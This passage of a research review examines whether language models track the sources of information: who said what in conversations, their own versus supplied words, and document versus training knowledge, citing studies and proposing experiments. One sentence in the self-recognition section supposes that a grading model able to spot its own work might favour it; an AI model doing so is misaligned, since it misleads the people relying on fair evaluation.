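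*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", the drop was only 1.6%. For older models, the drop was 38.6% for a user's belief and 15.5% for a third person's.

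These models could evidently attribute a false belief to Mary, so their failure with users is probably not a failure of source monitoring. More likely, they have learned to correct users who say something false, even when the user has asked a different question. The older models' 15.5% may partly reflect real confusion. Zou said that reasoning models still showed inconsistencies, but the newest models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since.

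These questions are also very short, with one belief and one believer. A summary of a longer conversation can repeat a false claim without saying who made it. Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8% of their summaries stated something a speaker had said as fact. If a customer tells a bank's assistant that they paid the bill on Friday, such a summary might read "The customer paid the bill on Friday." The reader can no longer tell that this is only the customer's account, even though the summary hasn't attributed the claim to the wrong person.

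### Varying labels, styles and numbers separately

Most of the evidence favours the third view as an explanation of the largest errors. With a speaker label on every turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right speaker 94% of the time, and GPT-5.2-chat credited the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 100 answers to deliberately hard questions. Without labels, accuracy falls sharply in both novels and speech. The low scores on GroupMemBench, which tests memory for group conversations, also came mostly from retrieval rather than the answering model. The main exception is the small models that failed with a perfect transcript.

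The voice-swapping test seems to favour the first view, because models went by what a person was likely to say. But it can't test the other part of that view, that models follow style even when a clear label contradicts it, because a recording has no labels. These studies don't report which wrong person models credited when they made errors on labelled text. It could be the person who sounded most like the true speaker, as the first view predicts, or the one who spoke just before or after, as research on how models bind claims to speakers would suggest.

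An experiment could settle this by doing with names what Lee and colleagues did with voices. It would use a meeting transcript of fixed length in which each participant has certain opinions and a recognisable way of talking. A few test remarks, always worded the same, would clearly suit one participant. The experimenters would independently vary which name, if any, appears before a test remark, whether the participants' other turns sound different or alike, and the number of participants (3, 6 or 12). After each meeting, they would ask the model to identify who made each remark.

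If the first view is right, the model should often attribute a remark to Priya when it suits her but carries Tom's name, and it should do this less when everyone talks alike. If the second view is right, the model should make more errors as the number of people grows, and it should mostly mistake the speaker for someone who spoke nearby, regardless of how anyone sounds. If only the software is at fault, the model should answer "Tom" nearly every time his name is on the remark, and make errors only when the name is missing.

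## Can models tell their own words from other people's?

A model can try to tell whether it wrote something in two ways. If it wrote the words earlier in the same conversation, they are normally still in its context under the assistant tag, and it can look them up. If it wrote them in another conversation, it has no record of doing so and can only judge whether they sound like something it would write. A model may be good at one of these and very bad at the other.

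### A memory test with word pairs

Ranjan and colleagues tested how well models keep track of who said what within a conversation by adapting a task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring. The model gets the first word of a pair, such as "sugar", followed by either the second word ("sweet"), which it must copy, or a blank, which it must fill with a word of its own. Later it labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

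The researchers tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only about 17 billion per token.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word in the same reply or only a few turns later. All six identified 100% of their own words, but they could look these up, and a bias towards answering "internal" would also raise this score. When the steps came in separate turns, the smallest Gemma got only 47.9% of the supplied words right and called about half of them its own.

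Some errors on supplied words occurred because the model had failed to copy the word. The smallest Gemma failed to copy it 63.2% of the time when it had to do everything in one reply, and 10.4% of the time when the steps came in separate turns. Ranjan and colleagues scored "internal" as wrong in these cases, though they accept that the question is then badly posed. If a model receives "sweet" and writes "candy", then "candy" is its own word and "internal" is a reasonable answer.

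Copying failures don't explain all the errors, though. When the smallest Gemma copied a word correctly, it judged the source correctly every time if it answered in one reply, but only 53.5% of the time if the steps were spread over several turns.

### Testing after a delay

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before a test that showed only the first word of each pair. In half the runs, the model received feedback after every answer. Across all runs, the models were right for 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own.

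The table splits these averages by feedback. The last two columns give d′ and c from signal detection theory, calculated from the averages with "internal" counted as "mine".

| | Own words right | Supplied words right | Both together | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Averaging over six models hides large differences between them. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each run, most models were near zero without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

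The researchers take the better score on supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, in which perceived items leave richer traces than imagined ones. But judging by d′, most of the models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. The models tended to answer "external" by default, which may be a simpler explanation for the better score. One version of Gemma answered "external" for all its own words in nearly every run. People make the same kind of error in word-pair tasks, but they tell the sources apart well above chance.

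### What "delay" means for a language model

For a language model, the "delay" between the two parts of this test is just more text between a pair and the question about it, not a passage of time. PsychScanner's *Cognitive Tasks*, part of the guide to the software that ran the experiment, describes the study block and the test block as one continuous conversation. The software keeps every earlier message by default, according to PsychScanner's *Memory Types*.

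The test also doesn't quite measure whether a model can tell who wrote a word, because the model wrote the second word in both cases, either by copying it or by making it up. Both kinds of word therefore appear under the assistant tag. The cases differ in the user's message, which has either a word or a blank next to "sugar". To answer correctly, a model has to find that message and check which it contains. This is closer to the lookups in the research on binding than to a person trying to remember whether they saw a word or imagined it.

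The required format made the lookup harder. The models could answer with only a judgement and a confidence rating, so they couldn't first write out the pair they were looking for. A model that fails under these conditions might do well if it could reason before answering.

The weakness could still matter in practice. An assistant that can't check whether a figure came from the user or was its own guess may later treat the guess as the user's instruction.

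### What feedback changed

The averages in the table don't support Ranjan and colleagues' suggestion that feedback improved the models' judgements of their own words rather than just shifting their cut-off for saying "internal". Feedback removed the lean towards "external", but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.6%. Individual models moved in opposite directions. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, while the smallest Gemma's fell to −0.95. A d′ that far below zero means the model tended to give the wrong answer, which simple guessing wouldn't produce.

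This is odd, because after each pair in the study block, the model received feedback labeling it a "perceived" or an "imagined" trial. A model that found the right pair at test could have read the answer next to it.

The position of the feedback may have caused the trouble. Each message began with feedback on the previous pair, followed by the new pair, so a model that matched the feedback to the nearest pair would learn the wrong source. PsychScanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback* includes a list of 10 pairs in which supplied words and blanks mostly alternate. A model that read the feedback this way would mislabel 7 of the 9 pairs after the first. In the test block, a model that repeated the previous correct answer would also be wrong 7 times out of 9. Either habit could reverse a model's answers.

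PsychScanner's *Reality Monitoring Task* shows raw data that begin with the same four trials as that list, but the study may have used other orders too. Placing the feedback before the next message would show whether this is the cause.

Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7. In this experiment, excluding the words that models had failed to copy did not bring accuracy back up. With feedback, accuracy was 53.4% on words the models had copied correctly and 58.8% on words they hadn't.

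### Confidence

After the delay, a model's confidence was almost no guide to whether its answer was right. Within a run, average confidence for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering, as some were more confident than others regardless of accuracy.

Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback and 10 pairs, but it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time (chance would be 50%). Ranjan and colleagues warn that this may not mean the model misjudged individual answers. It gave different levels of confidence to supplied words and to its own, which can push the combined figure below 50%. For supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy with feedback.

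### Were the early pairs still in the context?

If the software had cut off the start of the conversation, the models would have had nothing to look up. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, and left the context length at the default, which Ollama's documentation gives as 4,096 tokens. When a conversation no longer fits, Ollama's code drops messages but always keeps the system message and the latest one.

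A rough estimate from the published prompts suggests that the runs without feedback fit into 4,096 tokens, while the longer runs with feedback did not. If so, cutting the input to fit may have distorted some of the results with feedback, but it can't explain why most models were near chance without feedback. It also can't explain the copying failures, because the word to copy was always in the latest message.

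The version of Ollama matters too, because the default context length has changed. An older default was 2,048 tokens, according to a code change by tidely in *ollama*. Newer versions default to as many as 256,000 tokens on machines with enough graphics memory, according to Ollama's *Context length*. That default came in 2026, though, and one of the study's data files dates from November 2025. Recording the exact context that each model received would remove the doubt.

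One later run hints that a better set-up might improve results. For a tutorial in May 2026, PsychScanner gave the task with feedback to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with room for 131,072 tokens. The model got all 10 sources right, each time with the highest confidence. Guessing would get all 10 right about once in 1,000 tries. But this was a single run, and gpt-oss-120b differs from the six models in several ways, including its ability to reason before answering.

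The gpt-oss-120b run also fits poorly with another of the study's conclusions. Because Llama 4 did no better than much smaller models, Ranjan and colleagues suggest that source memory depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not on its total size. But gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion, fewer than any of the six models in the study.

The study is therefore good evidence that some small and medium-sized open models lose track of what they were given within 20 pairs, at least when they must answer immediately. It tested no frontier model, so it can't show whether the best current models have the same problem.

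### Recognising text without a record of writing it

In other experiments, researchers show the model a text in a new conversation, with no record of who wrote it, and ask whether the model did.

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in early tests that several models could often pick out their own summaries without special training. The model was usually given two texts and chose the one it had written. Performance dropped sharply when it was given only one text and asked a yes-or-no question. Ackerman and Panickssery found that pushing one model's hidden states along a particular direction made it claim to have written any text. A model's tendency to claim texts can therefore change without any change in its ability to recognise its own.

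Larger tests then gave worse results. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models from several companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Every model then judged all the texts. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often linked good writing with these two families, which may explain the skew.

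Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written the text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Both are below the 90% that a model would get by always saying no, but this alone doesn't prove that the models can't recognise their own writing. A model that claimed 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would be telling them apart fairly well (a d′ of about 1.7), but its accuracy would still be only 80%.

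A second measure, F1, rules out performance that good. It combines the share of a model's claims of authorship that are right with the share of its own texts that it claims. The hypothetical model would score 44%, but all ten real models scored below 30%. GPT-5 and three others almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A policy that cautious would hide any ability to recognise its own writing.

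*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. In the self-recognition task, the model sees an original text and a continuation, and chooses the one it is more likely to have written. Nearly all the models beat chance on most of the 15 abilities. But a good score on self-recognition would be hard to interpret, because a model could choose whichever passage sounds more like an AI without recognising anything specific to its own writing.

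People in a pilot study recognised their own traces every time, so Li and colleagues set the human score at 100%. The comparison with models is not entirely fair, because people can usually remember writing a text and the models had no such memory.

### Hidden states that separate "self" from "other"

Zhou and colleagues argue that models contain information about whether they wrote a text but fail to use it. They tested three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters. When shown one text at a time, the models did no better than chance at saying whether they had written it, with average accuracies between 39% and 49%. Yet the hidden states for a model's own texts differed clearly from those for texts by people or ChatGPT.

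The researchers then built a method to exploit this difference. From 400 texts of each kind, they worked out the main directions along which the hidden states of "self" texts vary, and did the same for "other" texts. For a new text with hidden state h, they compared how much of h lies along each set of directions:

E_self = ‖V_selfᵀ h‖ and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀ h‖

Here the columns of V_self and V_other are the directions for each kind of text, and the bars denote a vector's length. If E_self was larger, the researchers changed the hidden state to push the model towards answering yes; otherwise, they pushed it towards no. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88% in the three models.

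This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that models register the source but don't use it. Texts by different writers differ in style, so it isn't surprising that a model's hidden states differ too. To tell whether it wrote a text, a model must also know which style is its own, and here the researchers supplied that knowledge by labeling the 400 texts. A fairer test would look for a signal marking text as the model's own that was there before anyone provided labels, and that worked on writers the researchers had not included.

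### The Assistant and the pirate

The most detailed study of what models go by looks at a model playing different characters. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles, as itself and as characters such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries and said whether it had written them. The table shows how likely it was to claim each kind of text when it wasn't playing a character. (G. calls this default character the Assistant.)

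| Text | Did this model write it? | Probability of claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written as the Assistant | Yes | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Summaries written as a librarian | Yes | 0.89 |
| Summaries written as a pirate | Yes | 0.05 |
| Summaries by the version without post-training | No | About as high as for its own |
| Summaries written by people | No | Near 0 |
| Famous texts, such as Shakespeare | No | Near 0 |

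The model classified text that sounded like the Assistant as its own, regardless of who wrote it, and classified text it had written while playing a pirate as someone else's. Across 22 characters, the further a character's hidden states were from the Assistant's, the less likely the model was to classify that character's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88).

Predictability doesn't fully explain which text a model claims as its own. A memorised speech is very easy for a model to predict, but the model still doesn't claim it (last row of the table). Among the characters, however, predictability helped explain which text the Assistant claimed. G. compared the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, when it read a character's text as the Assistant and as the character. The bigger the difference, the less often the Assistant claimed the text (−0.81).

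When the model judged texts while playing a character, it did not simply claim whatever was close to that character's style. Playing a pirate, it claimed 97% of the dragon's texts, but playing a dragon, it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. For characters very unlike the Assistant, the best predictor of a claim was this difference:

ΔH = H_Assistant(text) − H_character(text)

The H's are the model's average entropy on the text in each role. A model playing a dragon should therefore claim a text as its own if the text is easier to predict in that role than in the Assistant's. G. suggests that the model in effect compares two possibilities, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", and chooses the more likely one. When G. replaced the Assistant in the formula with other characters, none worked as well across the distinctive characters. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model,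 so it doesn't show that the model carries out this comparison.

These results are more positive than those of Bai and colleagues, and G. reports that Llama can also tell its summaries from those of other language models. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of text, and any of these could explain the difference. Bai and colleagues' ten models did not include a Llama model, and assistants made by different companies may write too much alike for models to tell their writing apart.

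### Recognising a style is not remembering an act

A person can recognise a letter as their own by the handwriting or by remembering that they wrote it. These two clues usually agree, but they disagree when the letter is a good forgery, which the person doesn't remember writing, or when the person wrote it in a disguised hand.

The model wrote the pirate summaries, but in a style that it doesn't treat as its own. Style also can't distinguish a model's text from text by another copy of the same model. If two copies of an assistant are working for different customers and one promises a refund, only a record can show which copy made the promise. A model that relied on style would take responsibility for the promise even if the other copy made it.

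For most practical purposes, the record is what matters. A user who asks "Did you suggest that, or did I?" wants to know what happened in this conversation, and we can't tell from a model's results on the tests of Bai and colleagues whether it will answer correctly. Self-recognition matters more when a model grades texts, since a model that can spot its own work might favour it.

### Reasoning, replies and a partner's role

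Internal source monitoring also involves distinguishing what a model said from what it only wrote in its private reasoning. An assistant confuses the two if it writes "as I mentioned" about an estimate that appeared only in its reasoning. The model wrote both texts, and they may sound similar. In several of the models that Ye and colleagues studied with probes, the hidden states did not clearly separate reasoning from other roles, so this confusion seems plausible. A fairly simple test could show whether it happens in practice. The model would produce one figure in its reasoning and another in its reply, and the user would then ask which of the two they had already seen. The harness would have to keep the reasoning in the context.

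Conversations between two models raise a different problem, usually called identity drift, in which one agent takes on the other's role. A buyer's agent might begin by asking about the price of a flat and end by describing its advantages, as if it were selling. The agent could still correctly identify which messages it had sent, so drift and misattribution need separate measurements.

If models guess roles from style, drift should be more common when the partner is another AI, because its messages sound like an assistant's but have the user tag. Rewriting those messages to sound like a person, without changing their content, should then reduce drift. If the harness causes the drift, the context should show a problem, such as a message under the wrong tag or a missing reminder of which side the agent is on.

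### Separating the record from the style

The style view predicts the Assistant's reaction to the pirate, but the model had no record to go by, so style was one of the few clues left. The delayed word-pair test did provide a record, but single words carry little style, and the researchers didn't examine hidden states to see whether the models that failed had kept the information. Ollama may also have cut off the early pairs, and a software problem like that can look like a failure of memory.

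A better experiment would test whether a model relies on the conversation record or on writing style to tell who made a suggestion. Experimenters could collect short suggestions written by a model and by a person, each writing both as the Assistant and as a pirate. They would place each suggestion in either the model's or the user's earlier turns, and later ask the model which of the two had made it. Because the question is about the conversation, the correct answer is the speaker whose turn contains the suggestion, whoever originally wrote it.

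A model that relies on style would label the Assistant-like suggestions as its own wherever they appear and the pirate's as someone else's, while a model that uses the record of which turn each suggestion came from would label nearly all of them correctly. If a model answered by style but a probe trained on both styles could still read the correct turn from its hidden states, that would support the view that models represent the source without using it. Running the test with and without room to reason would show whether reasoning lets a model that otherwise fails find the record.

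## Can models tell what they were given to read from what they learned in training?

When a model answers a question about a document, the answer may come from the document, from its training, or from both. Researchers have given models documents that contradict their training to see which source determines the answer, looked for signs of the source inside the model, and asked models where an answer came from. Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a model might follow every document it receives but be unable to identify the document afterwards as the source of its answer.

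### Why early studies disagreed

A knowledge conflict is a case where the context says one thing and the model's parametric knowledge says another. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by swapping names. In one of their altered texts, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They tested T5, an early language model that they had trained to answer questions from a passage, and summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

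M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that keep the original name, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. Other answers are left out. Models kept the original name up to 20% of the time when trained on one dataset and up to 75% of the time when trained on another.

Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily followed a document that contradicted what they had learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) sums up the disagreement as 47% of answers kept from memory in the earlier study against 96% following the context in the later one. These figures measure opposite things. If every answer had come from either memory or the context, the earlier models would have followed the context 53% of the time, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks.

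The best explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested both kinds of document on the same models. When the researchers only swapped a name in a text, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to give the answer they had learned in training. One altered text called London the capital of the USA but mentioned the Washington Monument in the same sentence, which left a clue to the right answer. When ChatGPT wrote a whole passage supporting a false answer, the models usually gave that answer. Since the models were the same, the documents must have made the difference. But when the models received one passage that supported their memory and one that contradicted it, they tended to give the answer from memory.

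### What changes the outcome

Later work confirms that a fluent passage is more persuasive. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about it. Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). Length alone doesn't explain this, because inserting unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question made some models follow the context more often and others less often. But the fluent passage also elaborated on the false claim, so its style may not be the only cause.

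The plausibility of a passage also affects whether a model follows it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates in retrieved passages and asked the same questions again. Qwen2.5-7B still answered with the original date in 4.6% of the cases they could classify when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

The number of passages seems to matter less than whether they agree. When Abbas and colleagues altered every mention of the date, they found no significant difference between one passage and ten. In an older study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models still gave memorised answers 2% to 15% of the time when the researchers altered all the passages, and favoured the original answer when the researchers altered only some of them.

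Models respond to a claim's stated source as well as its content. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models from 2024 and 2025 similarly worded claims, attributed either to the user or to a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 comparisons. Most models were poor at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. On average, they accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when the claim was wrong.

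Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and the like. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer stated in a one-sentence document. In the middle column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For the last column, which covers 100 of the questions, the models were told to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

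| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so nearly every time. DeepSeek's 53.4% partly reflects hedging, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in the condition that produced this figure. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

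The task therefore matters at least as much as the document. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts do little harm on tasks that need almost no background knowledge but a lot of harm on tasks that depend on it. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, changing only the phrasing of the question also shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points.

The strength of the memory also matters. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's answer 95.3% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.7% of the time for well-known ones. Wikipedia page views were the measure of how well known a subject was. The gap was 21 to 31 points for three of the other models and almost zero for Gemini. Some of the gap may exist because the models' first answers about obscure subjects were only guesses, since the five models got only 40% to 62% of all the questions right without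 a document.

How often a fact changes may also matter. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes the surprising result that a document could more easily override facts that never change than facts that change often. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but most of the facts in that test were stable.

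As with conflicting instructions, following a document doesn't show that a model has lost track of the source. The last column of the table is better evidence of whether models can tell sources apart. GPT-5.5 could almost always disregard the false document in its context when asked to. But it may have done this just by avoiding whatever the document said. A fairer test would include some correct documents, because a model using that strategy would get those questions wrong.

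### The misinformation effect in people

People also confuse what they first learned with what they read later. In the misinformation effect, something a person hears or reads after an event changes what they report having seen. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car at a stop sign, then asked them a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many later picked a slide with a yield sign as the one they had seen.

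One explanation is that people remember the yield sign but not that it came from the question. In a similar experiment in 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found that the error largely disappeared when they asked people where each item had come from, instead of only whether they had seen it.

The closest match in models to the error Loftus's participants made is giving the document's answer when the instructions ask for the model's own knowledge. DeepSeek V3 did this 71% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick about half the time, while the other three models rarely did. But Loftus's participants had to rely on memory for both the slide and the question, whereas the models still had the document in their context. A model that makes this error may therefore be following instructions badly rather than mistaking where the answer came from.

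### Reading the source from hidden states

Tests based on conflicts between a document and a model's training can't show whether the model keeps track of the source when the two agree. This is a serious gap, because Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real questions.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by building cases in which only one source could supply the answer. For their dataset, AttriWiki, they collected Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names in each. They then used three prompts to check whether the model under test could produce each name without the passage.

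If the model could supply a name unaided, the researchers removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one, so that both kinds of passage had something missing. For example, a model that can name Lisbon's river unaided would get a passage without the word "Tagus", ending in a cue such as "The river is called". The researchers recorded the model's hidden states as it completed the sentence.

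Their main probe blends the hidden states of all the layers, then applies one set of weights:

h̄ = Σ_l α_l h_l

P(from memory) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h̄ + b)))

The α's add up to 1 and show how much the probe relies on each layer. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, while guessing would give about 0.5. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of answer. Nearly all the weight fell on the middle and upper-middle layers.

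Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the two kinds of passage differed slightly in vocabulary, but far too little to explain the probe's 0.96. However, the passages also differ in whether they contain the answer, so the probe might only be detecting that the model is repeating a word from its context.

Brink and colleagues tested whether the linear probe only detects repetition, using passages that contained the right answer word for word but were about something else. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's fell to 0.54. The linear probe therefore picks up more than repetition, but repetition does mislead it. It also did fairly well (0.77 to 0.81) on knowledge conflicts, which were not in its training data. That result doesn't show whether it was relying on repetition, because in knowledge conflicts, too, only an answer from the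 context repeats a word from it.

When a passage contained the answer and the model had also learned it in training, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. The researchers conclude that models usually rely on the passage rather than their training in such cases. The probe could also have been reacting to repetition, and no one knows which source the model used.

Models made more errors when the probe indicated that they were relying on the wrong source. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, it made up to about 70% more errors if it relied on the passage. When only the passage had the answer, the model made about 30% more errors if it relied on memory. These increases are relative, and they don't prove that relying on the wrong source caused the errors, since a confusing question could cause both.

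### Deleting a passage to see whether it mattered

Another way to find the source of an answer is to delete a passage and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

score(i) = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

Suppose a user gives a model a brochure for a venue in Lisbon and asks how many seats the hall has and which river the city lies on. The brochure contains the correct answers to both questions, but the model had already learned the one about the river in training. The probabilities in the table are made up.

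| Answer | Passage deleted | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seats | The one about the hall | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
| The Tagus | The one about the river | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The Tagus | The one about parking | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The passage about the river supports the answer and the passage about parking has nothing to do with it, yet both score 0.01. A score near zero can mean that the passage is irrelevant, that the model didn't use it, or that the model used it but would have given the same answer without it. Two passages that contain the same information can also both score near zero, because deleting either one leaves the other.

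*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from programming. A documentation page correctly says that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a popular tool for handling data. If the model already learned this in training, the page may score so low that a system discards it, even though a user would need it to check the answer.

To test whether attribution scores can separate what a model was given to read from what it learned in training, researchers trained three open-weight models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back a second. Each test question came with three passages from each collection, in random order. The researchers then used four attribution methods to identify which passages came from the training texts. This relied on the assumption that if a relevant passage had little effect, the model already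 knew it. All four methods were right about half the time, about the same as guessing, and the best result was 52%.

The test may be a little harsh because its labels record which collection a passage came from rather than what the model used. A model may have learned little from some of the training texts, or may already have known facts from the held-out texts. But the scores clearly depended on what the model knew. Agreement between the rankings of passages before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

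Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as coming from the passages if the model reported the new value when the passages changed, and as coming from memory if it repeated the old value. ContextCite, one of the four methods Trinh and colleagues tested, scored 0.507 at separating these cases in Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another measure, which compares the model's uncertainty at the disputed word with and without the passages, did better, averaging 0.79 over six models. But it mostly detects what the model learned in training rather than what it used to answer. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

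This method of classifying answers also has a weakness, because a model might rely on a passage when it is true but reject it after someone alters it. The results for dates suggest this happens, since the share of answers classed as memory rose as the false date became less plausible.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

The simplest method is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" Each model answered, then labelled the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge". If the document said that the capital was Paris, the researchers expected the label "context". If the document was about Canada, they still expected the answer "Paris", but with the label "knowledge".

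Models gave the expected answer and the expected report in 92% to 100% of runs, except for OLMo-3-7B with unrelated documents (81% to 82%), mainly because it refused to answer. This suggests that models can report the source in simple cases, but the expected report may still be false. For example, a model that has just read that Paris is the capital of France may name the document as its source even though it answered from memory.

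The researchers mainly wanted to know how models arrive at these reports. A model could reread the document, compare its answer with what it knows, or use some trace left from when it answered. Like G. and Lindsey, the researchers changed some of the results a model stores for each token. They did this after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source.

| Change to the stored results | Reports that changed |
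|---|---|
| Removed those for the document | 0% |
| Replaced those for the document with those for a different document | 0% |
| Replaced those for the question and answer with those from a run that had the other source | 100% |

The models could quote the replacement document, but it made no difference to their reports. In the last row, the question and answer were identical in both runs, and the document was unchanged. Only the stored results differed, and the report followed them every time.

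This result is hard to explain if models judge the source only by how the text sounds, because the text was identical. It supports the view that models register the source, and it shows that they can use that information, at least when someone asks directly.

In the two smaller models, the researchers found directions in the stored results that controlled the report. Pushing along them reversed nearly every report, while random changes of the same size reversed almost none. Pushing along the same directions while the model was still answering made it switch to the other source in 51% to 85% of cases, even though its instructions said to use the original one. Random changes had much less effect, though they switched 24% of answers in one condition. The trace therefore seems connected to the choice of source as well as to the later report.

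Afendulev and colleagues don't claim to know exactly what the trace records. It may be that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was there. They analysed only runs in which the model had given the expected report, so they can't say why models sometimes name the wrong source. All the runs used the same wording of the question about the source.

Some models mention, without being asked, that a passage conflicts with what they learned in training. When Abbas and colleagues altered the passages, Qwen2.5-14B did this often. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave the passage's value, stated the one it had learned, and objected to the source. The five other models, all smaller, did this six times in total.

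Larger models may generally be better at this kind of reporting. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how it made decisions, while GPT-4o was not. However, reporting how a decision was made is a different task from naming the source of a fact.

The view that the surrounding software loses the source explains less here, because no role tag marks what a model learned in training. The software could still remove the evidence that an answer came from a document. If a harness drops a long document to save space and has the model process the rest of the conversation again, the model computes new results for the question and answer without the document. When the user then asks where the answer came from, the model may well say that it already knew. Afendulev and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the original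 results when they removed the document.

### When the document and the model agree

All of these methods work poorly when the document is correct and the model already knows the answer, which is probably common in practice. In such cases, both the document and the model's training may have contributed to the answer, but a forced choice between "context" and "knowledge" doesn't allow for that.

For another purpose, Longpre and colleagues replaced some names in documents with other names for the same person, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", so that the documents matched the facts the model had learned but not the wording. Experimenters could adapt this technique by training a model on invented facts that use one version of each name, then giving it documents that state the same facts with the other version. The version in the answer would show where the wording came from, and the documents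 would not contradict what the model had learned. Some documents should mention the other version without stating the fact, to check whether the model recalls the fact from training and copies only the name from the document.

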